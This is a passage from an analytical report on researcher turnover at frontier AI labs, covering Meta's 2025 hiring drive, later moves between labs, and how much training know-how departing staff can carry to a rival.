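|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V3 team | 8 | 22 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 11 | 31 | 40 |
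| DeepMind | 12 | 34 | 44 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 52 | 66 |
| Meta | 21 | 57 | 72 |

At the four American and British labs, about 11 to 21 people leave within six months and 40 to 72 within two years. Zeki's lower rates would give about 4 people for Anthropic and 14 for OpenAI after six months, and 15 and 49 after two years. Which estimate is closest depends mostly on how members of a training team differ from the rest of the company, and the DeepSeek lists are the only direct evidence here of that difference. They suggest a rate near the lower end, but they cover only one company in one country, with its own pay and job market.

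These figures count only the original 200 people. A lab normally replaces people who leave, and some of the replacements leave too, taking at least part of what the team knows. If the lab keeps the team at 200 and replacements leave at the same rate, 80 people leave over two years instead of 66 at OpenAI's rate, and 45 instead of 40 at Anthropic's.

At Anthropic's rate, between 5 and 17 people would usually leave in six months if each person decided independently. The Llama and AlphaFold cases show that they don't, so the real range is wider. A team may lose almost nobody for six months, and then a whole subgroup may leave in a week.

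### Whether departures follow a release

Departures probably cluster after a release. People may want to see their model out, get credit for it, and avoid letting down colleagues during the hardest months. They also have a financial reason to wait, since employees typically earn their shares in instalments over about four years (vesting) and can often sell shares in a private company only when the company arranges a sale.

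Vesting alone should not cause departures to bunch much around a release, though. The instalments run from the day each person was hired, so team members who joined at different times would reach their milestones at different times. A share sale or stock-market listing, by contrast, happens on the same day for everyone. Someone who had been waiting for the money could leave soon after, whether or not the lab had just released a model.

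Rivals have a reason to hire researchers before a release, because what a researcher knows is most valuable while the model is still secret. Guo's move fits this. LatePost reported his hiring on April 16, about a week before DeepSeek published V4, and DeepSeek had already marked him as departed in the V4 list. Everyone else marked as departed in the original version of a report also left before the release, since DeepSeek can only mark people who left before it finished the list.

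Eight members of the V3 team left in the 12 months between V3 and V3.2, seven in the five months between V3.2 and V4, and three in the five months between V4 and V4.1-Flash. At a constant rate, about four would have left in each five-month period. Seven or more would leave in such a period by chance about one time in eight, so the increase in early 2026 may be due to chance.

If it is real, there are at least three possible causes. People may have waited for V3.2 and then left, as the theory about releases predicts. Competitors may have been recruiting harder at the time. Bonuses may also have played a part, because many Chinese companies pay them annually before the Lunar New Year, which fell in mid-February, and employees often change jobs after receiving them. The lists can't distinguish between these causes because they show only that someone left between one report and the next.

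Frequent releases make the question harder to answer for any lab. When releases are as little as six weeks apart, as at OpenAI, nearly everyone who quits does so shortly after one release and shortly before another. A useful test would need the exact date each person left, the date they last worked on a particular model, and the dates of share sales. SignalFire's two-year retention figures and Zeki's hiring ratios are much too coarse for this.

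The evidence on equity is also weak. A stock market listing should be the clearest test of whether equity keeps people at a lab, because it lets thousands of employees sell shares on the same day. But Anthropic's shares only began trading in November 2026, and its low turnover before then can't show how many people will leave afterwards.

If half of the people who would have left the team of 200 during a six-month run waited until the model was out, a lab with Anthropic's retention would lose about five people during the run instead of 11, and the other five or six soon after. The total after two years would be about the same.

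## Meta's recruitment in 2025 and the hiring contest that followed

A yearly departure rate describes a lab's ordinary losses, but a rival with enough money can also hire away a group of colleagues within weeks, as Meta did to OpenAI in June 2025. The other labs responded with higher pay and their own recruiting drives. By the end of 2026, some prominent researchers had worked for three competitors in two years.

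### Why Meta went recruiting

Meta released Llama 4, a family of freely downloadable language models, in April 2025. Jackson (2025) writes in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* that the company had delayed it at least twice because it did poorly on technical benchmarks and in conversation. After the release, experts noticed that the version Meta had entered on LMArena, a public leaderboard, was different from the one it had released. Meta also kept postponing Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, while Meta had none.

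In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that labels training data. That was about a fifth of the $64 billion to $72 billion Meta planned to spend on data centres that year. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta as part of the deal and became its chief AI officer. According to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Scale had helped develop almost all the leading models, so Wang presumably knew a good deal about what data rival labs were ordering.

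Nat Friedman, an investor who had run the software site GitHub, joined Meta to lead AI products and applied research. Meta reportedly put billions into his venture firm to recruit him. It also hired his business partner, Daniel Gross, according to The Decoder's *Meta founds Superintelligence Labs with top acquisitions from OpenAI and Google*. Gross had been chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that its co-founder Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had refused to sell to Meta.

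Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself. Jackson writes that Zuckerberg read AI research papers, compiled a list of the most-cited authors and interviewed candidates. In a June 30 memo to staff, he put all of Meta's AI teams into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and named eleven recruits.

### The eleven recruits

The table gives each person's last employer and the work that Zuckerberg credited them with.

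| Recruit | Came from | Work listed in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning; the o-series reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o voice mode, o4-mini; led multimodal post-training |
| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o image generation; earlier image models at Google |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, image generation, the Operator agent |
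| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o and its mini version, o1-mini, o3-mini, o3, o4-mini; led a post-training group |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o; led the perception team; earlier co-led multimodal work on Gemini |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4.1, o3, all the mini models; led synthetic data |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Technical lead for Gemini pretraining; reasoning in Gemini 2.5; earlier Gopher and Chinchilla |
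| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Post-training, coding and reasoning for Gemini; earlier perception models for Waymo's self-driving cars |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Inference, the running of finished models; previously 11 years at Meta |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame | Technical lead for the voice assistant Maya; formerly at Google |

The Decoder lists Schalkwyk under Google, where he had been a Fellow, but he came to Meta from Sesame, a maker of AI hardware.

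Eight of the eleven had worked on reasoning models, six of them on OpenAI's o-series. Meta lacked a model of this kind. Training one depends heavily on reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had published little about its methods. Someone who had built o3 would know which tasks and scoring methods had worked, and roughly how much computation to spend on them.

The knowledge was also recent, as OpenAI had released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, about two and a half months before the memo. Several recruits had worked on the same models, so they could check each other's memories and keep using shared habits. This matters most for tacit knowledge, which is hard for one person to pass on to a new team.

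Pretraining was less well represented among the recruits. Only Rae's entry mentions it directly, though Lin had worked on GPT-4.5 and Zhao on GPT-4. Meta had trained large models for years and may have felt it needed less help there, but the list could equally reflect who was willing to move.

Zuckerberg's memo introduced new colleagues to his staff, so its descriptions of them are probably generous. He calls each of six hires a "co-creator" of one or more models, but hundreds of people work on models that large, and the title doesn't show which part each of them built.

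OpenAI lost few people to Meta. Besides the seven in the memo, three researchers in its Zurich office, Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, had left together for Meta the week before. At the annual departure rates of 14% to 20% estimated earlier for OpenAI, a lab with 1,000 researchers and engineers would lose 12 to 17 people in an ordinary month. But people who leave in the ordinary way go to many employers and know about different projects, while Meta got ten people at about the same time, at least five of whom had worked on o4-mini.

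### What Meta paid

In mid-June, before most of these people had left, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed on his brother Jack's podcast that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million and that "none of" OpenAI's best people had accepted.

The Verge reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that Altman was exaggerating the figure. Bosworth said that only a few people in senior positions could get that much, and that the sum was a total pay package rather than a signing bonus. Beyer wrote on X that he and his two Zurich colleagues had not received $100 million bonuses. Both sides had reasons to distort the figure, since Altman wanted to make people who accepted look greedy and Meta didn't want every future candidate to ask for $100 million.

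Later reports suggest that Altman's figure was about right for a few people but that he had the form of payment wrong. Wired reported offers of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, though a Meta spokesman said the press had misrepresented the packages. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down an offer of half as much.

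The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. The Wall Street Journal reported that it could be worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, assuming top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. Meta called the description inaccurate. Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta in October 2025.

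No one has published these contracts, so the reported sums come from people who knew of the offers and may have wanted them to look large. Meta could afford even the higher figures. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 50 researchers and engineers hired by August, over 20 of them from OpenAI. If each of 50 had received $100 million over four years, which is surely too high, the cost would have been $1.25 billion a year, about 2% of Meta's planned spending on data centres in 2025. A lab that spends so much on machines can justify a very high salary for someone who makes them slightly more productive.

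### OpenAI's response, the pause and the first exits

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo obtained by Wired that the losses felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and he promised to revise pay. In August, The Verge reported that about 1,000 OpenAI researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the company, would receive special bonuses of a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. OpenAI would pay the bonuses quarterly over two years, which gave people a reason to stay until the last instalment. Meta's campaign therefore made it more expensive for OpenAI to keep hundreds of people who never had an offer from Meta.

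In August, Wang led what Fortune (2025) described as another reshuffle of Meta's AI work. The Wall Street Journal reported the same week that Meta had stopped hiring in the AI division and barred staff from moving between its teams, unless Wang approved an exception. A company spokesman called this routine planning after a period of rapid growth.

Wired reported that two recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had already returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta. The Financial Times reported that Zhao, the ChatGPT co-creator in the memo, had also threatened to return and had signed papers with OpenAI. Meta had named him chief scientist of the new division in July. Meta said that some people always change their minds during an intense recruiting drive.

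A newcomer can spread know-how in less than a month, because a few conversations are enough to explain which approach a former lab dropped. Someone who leaves that soon also takes a little knowledge back. Verma and Knight would have seen how Meta's new lab was organised and who was in it, though they had hardly any time to learn how it trained models.

### Hiring the staff without buying the company

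Before Meta's campaign began, large companies were already using licence-and-hire deals to hire most of a start-up's key people at once. In these deals, the buyer pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology, and the start-up uses the money to pay its investors and employees. The founders and selected researchers then leave to work for the buyer, while the start-up remains a separate company with the remaining staff.

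Google's $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI in 2024 took this form. Noam Shazeer had left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot that he and Daniel De Freitas had built there, according to the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 (*三天内连失两位传奇*, 2026). A few months before Google's deal, Microsoft had struck a similar one with Inflection AI, reportedly paying about $620 million for the licence and another $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. In July 2025, after OpenAI's plan to buy the coding company Windsurf fell through, Google paid $2.4 billion for a licence and hired Windsurf's chief executive and part of its research staff.

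Such a deal is fast, and its licence lets the buyer use what the researchers know, at least for the technology it covers. When researchers leave one at a time, their old employer can accuse them of taking trade secrets. The buyer also gets people who already work well together, so their tacit knowledge arrives largely intact.

Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale instead of taking a licence. ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment* explains that this approach lets Zuckerberg bring in people and companies without taking a controlling interest, which might attract government scrutiny. Scale lost its chief executive but continued to operate.

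Meta continued to recruit teams in 2026. Early in the year it hired the team behind Dreamer, a maker of tools for building AI agents. In June it recruited the staff of Virtue AI, including co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. The start-up tests AI systems for security flaws and had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* describes the Virtue AI hire as part of a wider preference for recruiting specialist teams rather than acquiring whole companies.

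The Virtue AI group had left Meta by October. A Meta spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). People Matters attributes the split to different ways of working and says that Meta let the team go, so the group probably did not leave for a better offer. Meta had divided the team between two parts of the division, with Li and Song under Friedman and Koyejo under the head of its fundamental research lab. That may have reduced the advantage of hiring a group that knew how to work together.

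### The moves of 2026

In 2026 people moved in every direction, including back to labs they had left.

| Month | Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz | Thinking Machines | OpenAI |
| May | Andrej Karpathy | His own education start-up | Anthropic |
| June | Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI |
| June | John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| July | Lilian Weng | Thinking Machines | OpenAI |
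| August | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le, Oriol Vinyals | Google | Discovery Loop |
| August | Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta |
| September | Andrew Tulloch | Meta | Not announced |
| October | Virtue AI team | Meta | Not announced |

Thinking Machines lost four co-founders in about a year. Tulloch went to Meta, and Zoph, Metz and Weng went to OpenAI, where all three had worked before. OpenAI rehired people who knew its methods and had since seen how a competitor worked, while Thinking Machines lost a good part of the experience it was founded on.

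Metz made the most moves. He left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned in early 2026 and joined Meta that August, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026). Depending on his job during his roughly seven months back at OpenAI, he may have known about models it had not yet released when Meta hired him.

Weng announced on Tuesday, July 28, that she was leaving Thinking Machines because of her health, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that she was coming back. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she had been ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before and that she blamed constant stress and workload. At OpenAI she was to work on using AI models to build better ones. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* adds that the demands of being a co-founder had worn her down and that she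 wanted a narrower role.

Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI on June 18 and Jumper his to Anthropic on June 19. Altman wrote that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI's first day. Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, had joined Anthropic's pretraining team a month earlier. Anthropic gained an experienced pretraining researcher without taking a current employee from another lab.

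Dean's exit was friendlier than most. He had joined Google in 1999 as its 30th employee and became its chief scientist. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, the company he started with three colleagues to automate machine learning, science and engineering, according to Hindustan Times' *Google’s 30th employee and chief scientist Jeff Dean quits after 27 years*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in a message reproduced in Financial Express' *DeepMind leads Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat powered Google* that Google will also provide computing and work with the start-up on machine-learning systems. These ties give Google a share in what its former staff build and some chance of learning from them, neither of which it would have had if they had joined OpenAI.

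Google still lost them. Dean was less involved in products than before, but he still linked the teams that built Google's AI software with those that designed its chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Googlers Contend With Exit Of AI Pioneer And 'Most Google Person'*. Few people would have known both sides as well. Current and former employees said morale fell after the leadership changes, and they expected Google to find recruiting harder.

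Tulloch's departure is some evidence that people wait for a release before they leave. According to a person briefed on the matter, Tulloch put off leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant (Albergotti 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Meta announced them on September 8, and news of his exit came the next day. This is one case with one unnamed source, but it is more direct evidence than anything in DeepSeek's contributor lists.

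### Why people move

Money is the most visible reason, but shares in a private company can matter more than salary. If a lab gives a new employee shares worth $2 million and the lab's value then rises fivefold, the shares are worth $10 million. Meta was already one of the largest listed companies in the world, and few people expected its value to grow fivefold in a few years, so it had to offer far more upfront to compete. This partly explains why Meta's offers were so large and why some people still refused them.

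The people who have made the most money are those who left to found a company. Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI, and each had a stake worth more than $20 billion after the company's listing in November 2026, according to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*. The $1.5 billion reportedly offered to Tulloch is less than a tenth of that, though most start-ups never make their founders nearly as rich. Dean and his three colleagues had presumably earned enough at Google not to need the money, so the freedom to choose their own research probably mattered more to them.

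Axios reports that some researchers also worry about losing their bargaining power once AI systems can do more of the work of improving AI models. If many researchers share this fear, they will move sooner and ask for more, and turnover could rise even while the labs keep raising pay.

Researchers often say they move for computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Computing power may have mattered to Shazeer, who had complained that Google cut his team's allotment shortly before he left. An executive recruiter told Axios that the motive was partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world". These motives are hard to separate from outside, because someone who moves to a lab with more chips usually gets more money too.

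The labs describe their own hires in flattering terms. During Meta's campaign, Altman told OpenAI staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", implying that people who stayed cared about the work and those who left cared about the pay. Yet OpenAI answered Meta's offers with bonuses and rehired people who had left for Meta. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has worried that some new hires come for the money even at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for a sense of mission.

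钛媒体 instead attributes Google's staff losses to a conflict between its advertising business and the ambitions of researchers who want to build the most advanced AI. Some former DeepMind staff did object to the shift towards products. But Meta also makes its money from advertising, and it hired dozens of leading researchers in 2025. The argument better explains the departures of people who dislike commercial pressure than moves across the field as a whole, since OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products.

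The balance in hiring changed again when Anthropic's shares began trading. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published that day, Palazzolo asked what the listing would mean for the company's staff. Anthropic also lost a recruiting advantage, because it could no longer offer new hires shares that might jump in value when the company went public. OpenAI had not yet listed, so it could still make that offer.

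## What a departing researcher can take along

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab normally hands back the laptop and loses access to the code, the data and the records of past experiments, but keeps their memories and skills. The table sorts training know-how by how well a departing researcher can take it along. The column on how quickly each kind loses value is a rough judgement, because nobody has measured this.

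| Kind of know-how | Who holds it | Does memory suffice? | How fast it loses value | What the new lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An idea that fits in one sentence | Most people on the project | Yes | Often within a year, once a rival guesses or publishes it | Chips and staff to test it |
| Numbers and settings | The people who tuned the model | For a few key ratios | Within months, as designs change | A similar model, and small runs to adjust the values |
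| Data recipes | Data and post-training teams | For the principles, not for the data | Over a year or so | Raw data, paid experts, a strong model to generate examples |
| What failed | Whoever ran the experiments | For the result, less for the exact conditions | Unevenly | Similar experiments under way |
| Skill with large clusters | Infrastructure engineers | Yes, as a skill | Over several years | A cluster of comparable size |
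| Documents and code | Anyone with access | No | Within months, as the old lab rewrites them | Similar machines, and people who understand the code |

### Ideas, settings, data and code

The idea behind OpenAI's reasoning models can be stated in one sentence: after pretraining, reinforcement learning rewards the model for working its way to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that such techniques cut the pretraining needed for a given performance about tenfold. GPT-4.5 cost roughly $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, an equally good model would have cost $20 million to pretrain and the same $2 million to post-train.

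Anyone on OpenAI's o1 project could have told a rival that its approach worked, but the idea soon became public anyway. OpenAI showed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own method four months later. By the time Meta hired people from OpenAI's reasoning teams, anyone could learn the idea from DeepSeek's paper, so Meta was presumably paying for other kinds of know-how.

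Dario Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that, while at OpenAI, he had shown only a few people his memo on the "big blob of compute", an early argument for training models with ever more computing power. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, while discussing industrial espionage, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Someone who understands those lines can rewrite them at the next lab without copying a file.

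Some numbers are just as easy to remember. Until 2022, most labs built language models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments showed that developers should increase model size and training text in proportion, with roughly 20 tokens (word fragments) for each of the model's adjustable numbers. DeepMind published this ratio, but if it had kept it secret, anyone on the team could have taken it to a competitor, including Jack Rae, whom Meta later hired.

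Most settings transfer less well. The best learning rate (how much each training step adjusts the model), for instance, depends on the model's design and scale, so the new lab has to find it again with small runs. A newcomer who knows roughly where to look can shorten the search. OpenAI's report on *GPT-4* left out the model's size, the hardware, the computation used, the construction of the dataset and the training method, which suggests the company thought rivals could use these details.

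A data recipe covers which sources to use, how to filter and mix them, and which examples to generate artificially. Shengjia Zhao, who led OpenAI's synthetic data work before joining Meta, would know which kinds of generated examples had helped and which had made models worse, but he couldn't have memorised the examples themselves. Meta would have to generate its own, which requires already having a good model.

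Researchers tend to remember failures, though often not the exact conditions. The public knows little about OpenAI's Arrakis except that the company abandoned it, but someone who worked on it could warn a rival off the same design. By Denain and Wu's figures, about $4.5 billion of OpenAI's 2024 research computing budget went to work other than final runs. If one person's memory of dead ends saved a lab of that size 1% of such spending, it would save $45 million a year. But an old failure can also mislead, because a method that did badly in a small model may work in a larger one, and a lab that trusts the newcomer too readily won't try it.

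Skill with large clusters goes out of date more slowly, though each new generation of chips makes some of it obsolete. Tootoonchian, the OpenAI system architect whom Lockwood quotes, said the GPT-4.5 team had to train across several clusters because no single one had enough chips. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes how rare bugs caused "silent correctness failures", in which the machines keep running but compute wrong results. An engineer who has traced one such fault knows how to look for the next. This experience is much less useful at a lab with a few hundred chips, where rare faults seldom show up.

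Engineers eventually build part of their skill into software. By the same account, the GPT-4.5 project left OpenAI able to retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people. Code now does much of what engineers once did by hand, and they can't take that code with them when they leave.

Nobody can memorise a whole code base, so taking one means copying files, as a former xAI engineer allegedly did. These files are the most complete record of how a lab trains its models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Amodei whether a Chinese group with Anthropic's blueprints or code could build a lab that competes with the leading American companies. Amodei wasn't sure it could do so quickly, but the possibility worried him. Stolen code goes out of date as training runs grow. Amodei said that at a scale no one has tried before, engineers have to do every component in a new way, and surprisingly simple ones can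 cause trouble.

### The value of a lead in computing power

The value of know-how can be measured by how much more computing power a lab would need without it. If better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year, a lab whose methods are t years behind needs a^t times as much computation to train an equally good model. A newcomer who closes the whole gap is therefore worth as much to that lab as multiplying its computing power by a^t.

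In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast better methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F as C = k log F + b, where k measures how much extra computation helps and b measures how good the methods are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, because models in one generation share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

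The estimate is very uncertain because each generation of Llama supplied only four models. The first two generations give 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, which the researchers distrust. Their full range is 1 to 50. When they looked at the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable ones, they got 9, with a range of 3 to 40. This figure may be more relevant for someone who leaves a lab with unusually efficient methods.

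Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2 to 6, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year. The table shows what a lead would be worth at each of these rates.

| Yearly factor a | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
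| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 4 | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 6 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 9 | 1.7 times | 3 times | 9 times |

OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024. With methods six months ahead of its own, it could have cut that to about $290 million if training efficiency improves by a factor of a = 3 each year, or $200 million if a = 6. Over the full range of a, from 1 to 50, a six-month lead could give no advantage or as much as the equivalent of seven times the computing power.

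The top labs may be less than six months apart. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 lay within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale. The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, so the gap between first and tenth was about four months of progress. Some of that gap came from bigger clusters, which a departing researcher cannot take along. But the comparison covers only released models, and staff also know about methods that their lab has not yet used in a product.

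Progress is uneven, although the formula treats it as smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. Most of the rest came from the change of proportions that Chinchilla introduced. A researcher who left with knowledge of either advance would have taken far more than an average year's progress, while one who left between them would have taken far less. By the same formula, the tenfold saving from reasoning training equals about 15 months of ordinary progress at a = 6, or 25 months at a = 3.

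The value also depends on how much computing power the new lab has. In the same study, ten years of better methods cut the computation needed only about 20-fold in very small training runs of 10^16 operations, compared with 22,000-fold in an earlier estimate for language models in general. These figures correspond to a = 1.35 and a = 2.7. The largest runs now exceed 10^26 operations, so the experiments don't measure the savings at the frontier, but they suggest that a lab with few chips gains less from a frontier lab's methods than the formula implies.

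A new hire rarely brings the old lab's whole lead. Someone who brings a share f of it, measured on the same logarithmic scale, is worth a^(ft), so half of a six-month lead is worth as much as a full three-month one. A mandatory waiting period also reduces the value, because the new employer keeps improving during it. After twelve months of waiting, nothing is left of a twelve-month lead. The formula overstates this loss for engineers whose main asset is skill with large clusters, because that skill outlasts any particular method.

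### Skill that people cannot write down

The best-known study of how tacit knowledge travels is *The TEA Set* by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974), which traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. The device was small and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later interviewed their North American sources.

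No one Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a longer period. Scientists twice tried to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built the laser, and failed both times.

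Rivalry was part of the reason. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they didn't think to ask about. But the builders themselves often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossibly difficult. Two other laboratories built working lasers with cruder electrodes. One had filed them roughly to shape, and the other had used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

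Model builders can be wrong about their own work, as OpenAI's staff were when they voted on the cause of the GPT-4.5 faults. An engineer who left before the staff found the bug would probably have taken the wrong explanation to the next lab. The failed attempts to learn through a go-between suggest that an executive who has read every report on a run can teach a rival less than an engineer who kept the run going.

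The comparison with building lasers does not hold for code. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie's definition of explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents or computer files. By that definition, a lab's training code, settings and logs are explicit, and they describe a training run far more completely than a drawing describes a laser. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, but it never worked. Two similar clusters that run the same code on the same data, however, should produce models of about the same quality.

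Written instructions still leave gaps. A later article on the TEA laser included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory using it began by phoning its authors to check the measurements. After the call, the laboratory decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Training code has similar gaps, because it records which settings the engineers chose but seldom why, or which ones to change for a larger run. Collins warned that the field he had picked suited his argument unusually well because it was new and experimental.

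MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded from the historical record and designers' recollections that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that people pass on in person. If design stopped and no new generation learned those skills, a country that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent part of it. In a short version for The Independent, they wrote that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

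Written sources can take a beginner far. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design a nuclear bomb using unclassified sources in the 1960s. They produced a credible design, but only on paper. To build it, they would have needed much of what Dennis lists as prerequisites in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants and an institution able to manage a large construction project.

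A model builder with the right code and enough chips is closer to a finished product than those three physicists were. A lab can also test an idea on a small model in days, whereas a weapons designer gets few full tests, so a capable team can recover lost skills by trial and error faster than weapons designers could. The argument about uninvention fits the largest training runs best. If every lab stopped them for ten years, the papers and code would survive, but few people would still know how to keep 100,000 chips working together.

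### One person and a team

Presumably none of the people who built GPT-4.5 understood all of it in depth. Labs also restrict knowledge on purpose. While OpenAI was developing o1, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which relays a Financial Times report. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. Such a rule leaves fewer people who could tell a rival about the project, but each of them could still tell a great deal. OpenAI has since refined the policy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also describes stricter vetting of staff and says the company reportedly sped up its security changes after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025.

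Suppose each member of a training team knows a random fifth of the recipe well enough to rebuild that part. One leaver then takes 20% of the recipe, five together take 67% and ten take 89%. If the old lab is six months ahead and training efficiency grows sixfold a year (a = 6), getting the whole recipe would be equivalent to multiplying the new lab's computing power by 2.4. Hiring one person would multiply it by 1.2, five people by 1.8 and ten people by 2.2. Most of the gain comes from the first few people, though any one of them alone would bring only a small part of it.

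Colleagues who leave together usually know many of the same things. The ten researchers who left OpenAI for Meta in June 2025 probably knew less between them than ten people from ten different projects would have, but the overlap made their knowledge more reliable.

A team may also hold knowledge that none of its members has alone. Taber, reviewing Collins's 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, explains that Collins came to see an important part of tacit knowledge as belonging to society rather than to individuals. Collins had whole societies in mind, but a training team also shares knowledge of this kind, such as a sense of which warning signs justify stopping a run. A researcher who joins a new team alone and stops a run on a hunch has to persuade strangers, whereas former teammates already know whose hunches to trust.

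Anthropic began with a group of this kind. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that he and some colleagues at OpenAI had believed more strongly than most people there that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that something beyond scale was also necessary. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described the founders as people who were good at scaling models and at making them safe. They left with the idea, much of the skill and the habit of working together, but without OpenAI's computers. In an interview published by the investment firm a16z, the host recalled a phone call from Amodei and a co-founder before they started the company. Amodei thought they could get by with "like $500", meaning $500 million, though the host assumed he meant $500,000.

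## How much the new employer gains

A new employer gains from an engineer's know-how only if people there use it. Management researchers have tried since the 1990s to measure how often this happens, mostly in the semiconductor industry, where engineers changed firms often and companies patented heavily. A patent names its inventors and the company that owns it, so researchers can follow people from one firm to another. It also cites earlier patents, which gives a rough record of whose ideas the inventors built on.

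### Patent studies

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, examined whether the moves of important patent holders explain why knowledge stays within some regions. Where engineers changed firms often, companies drew more on patents from their own region. Turnover was unusually high in Silicon Valley, where electronics firms in the 1970s lost more than 35% of their staff a year on average, and small firms as much as 59%. These rates are well above OpenAI's 14% to 20%.

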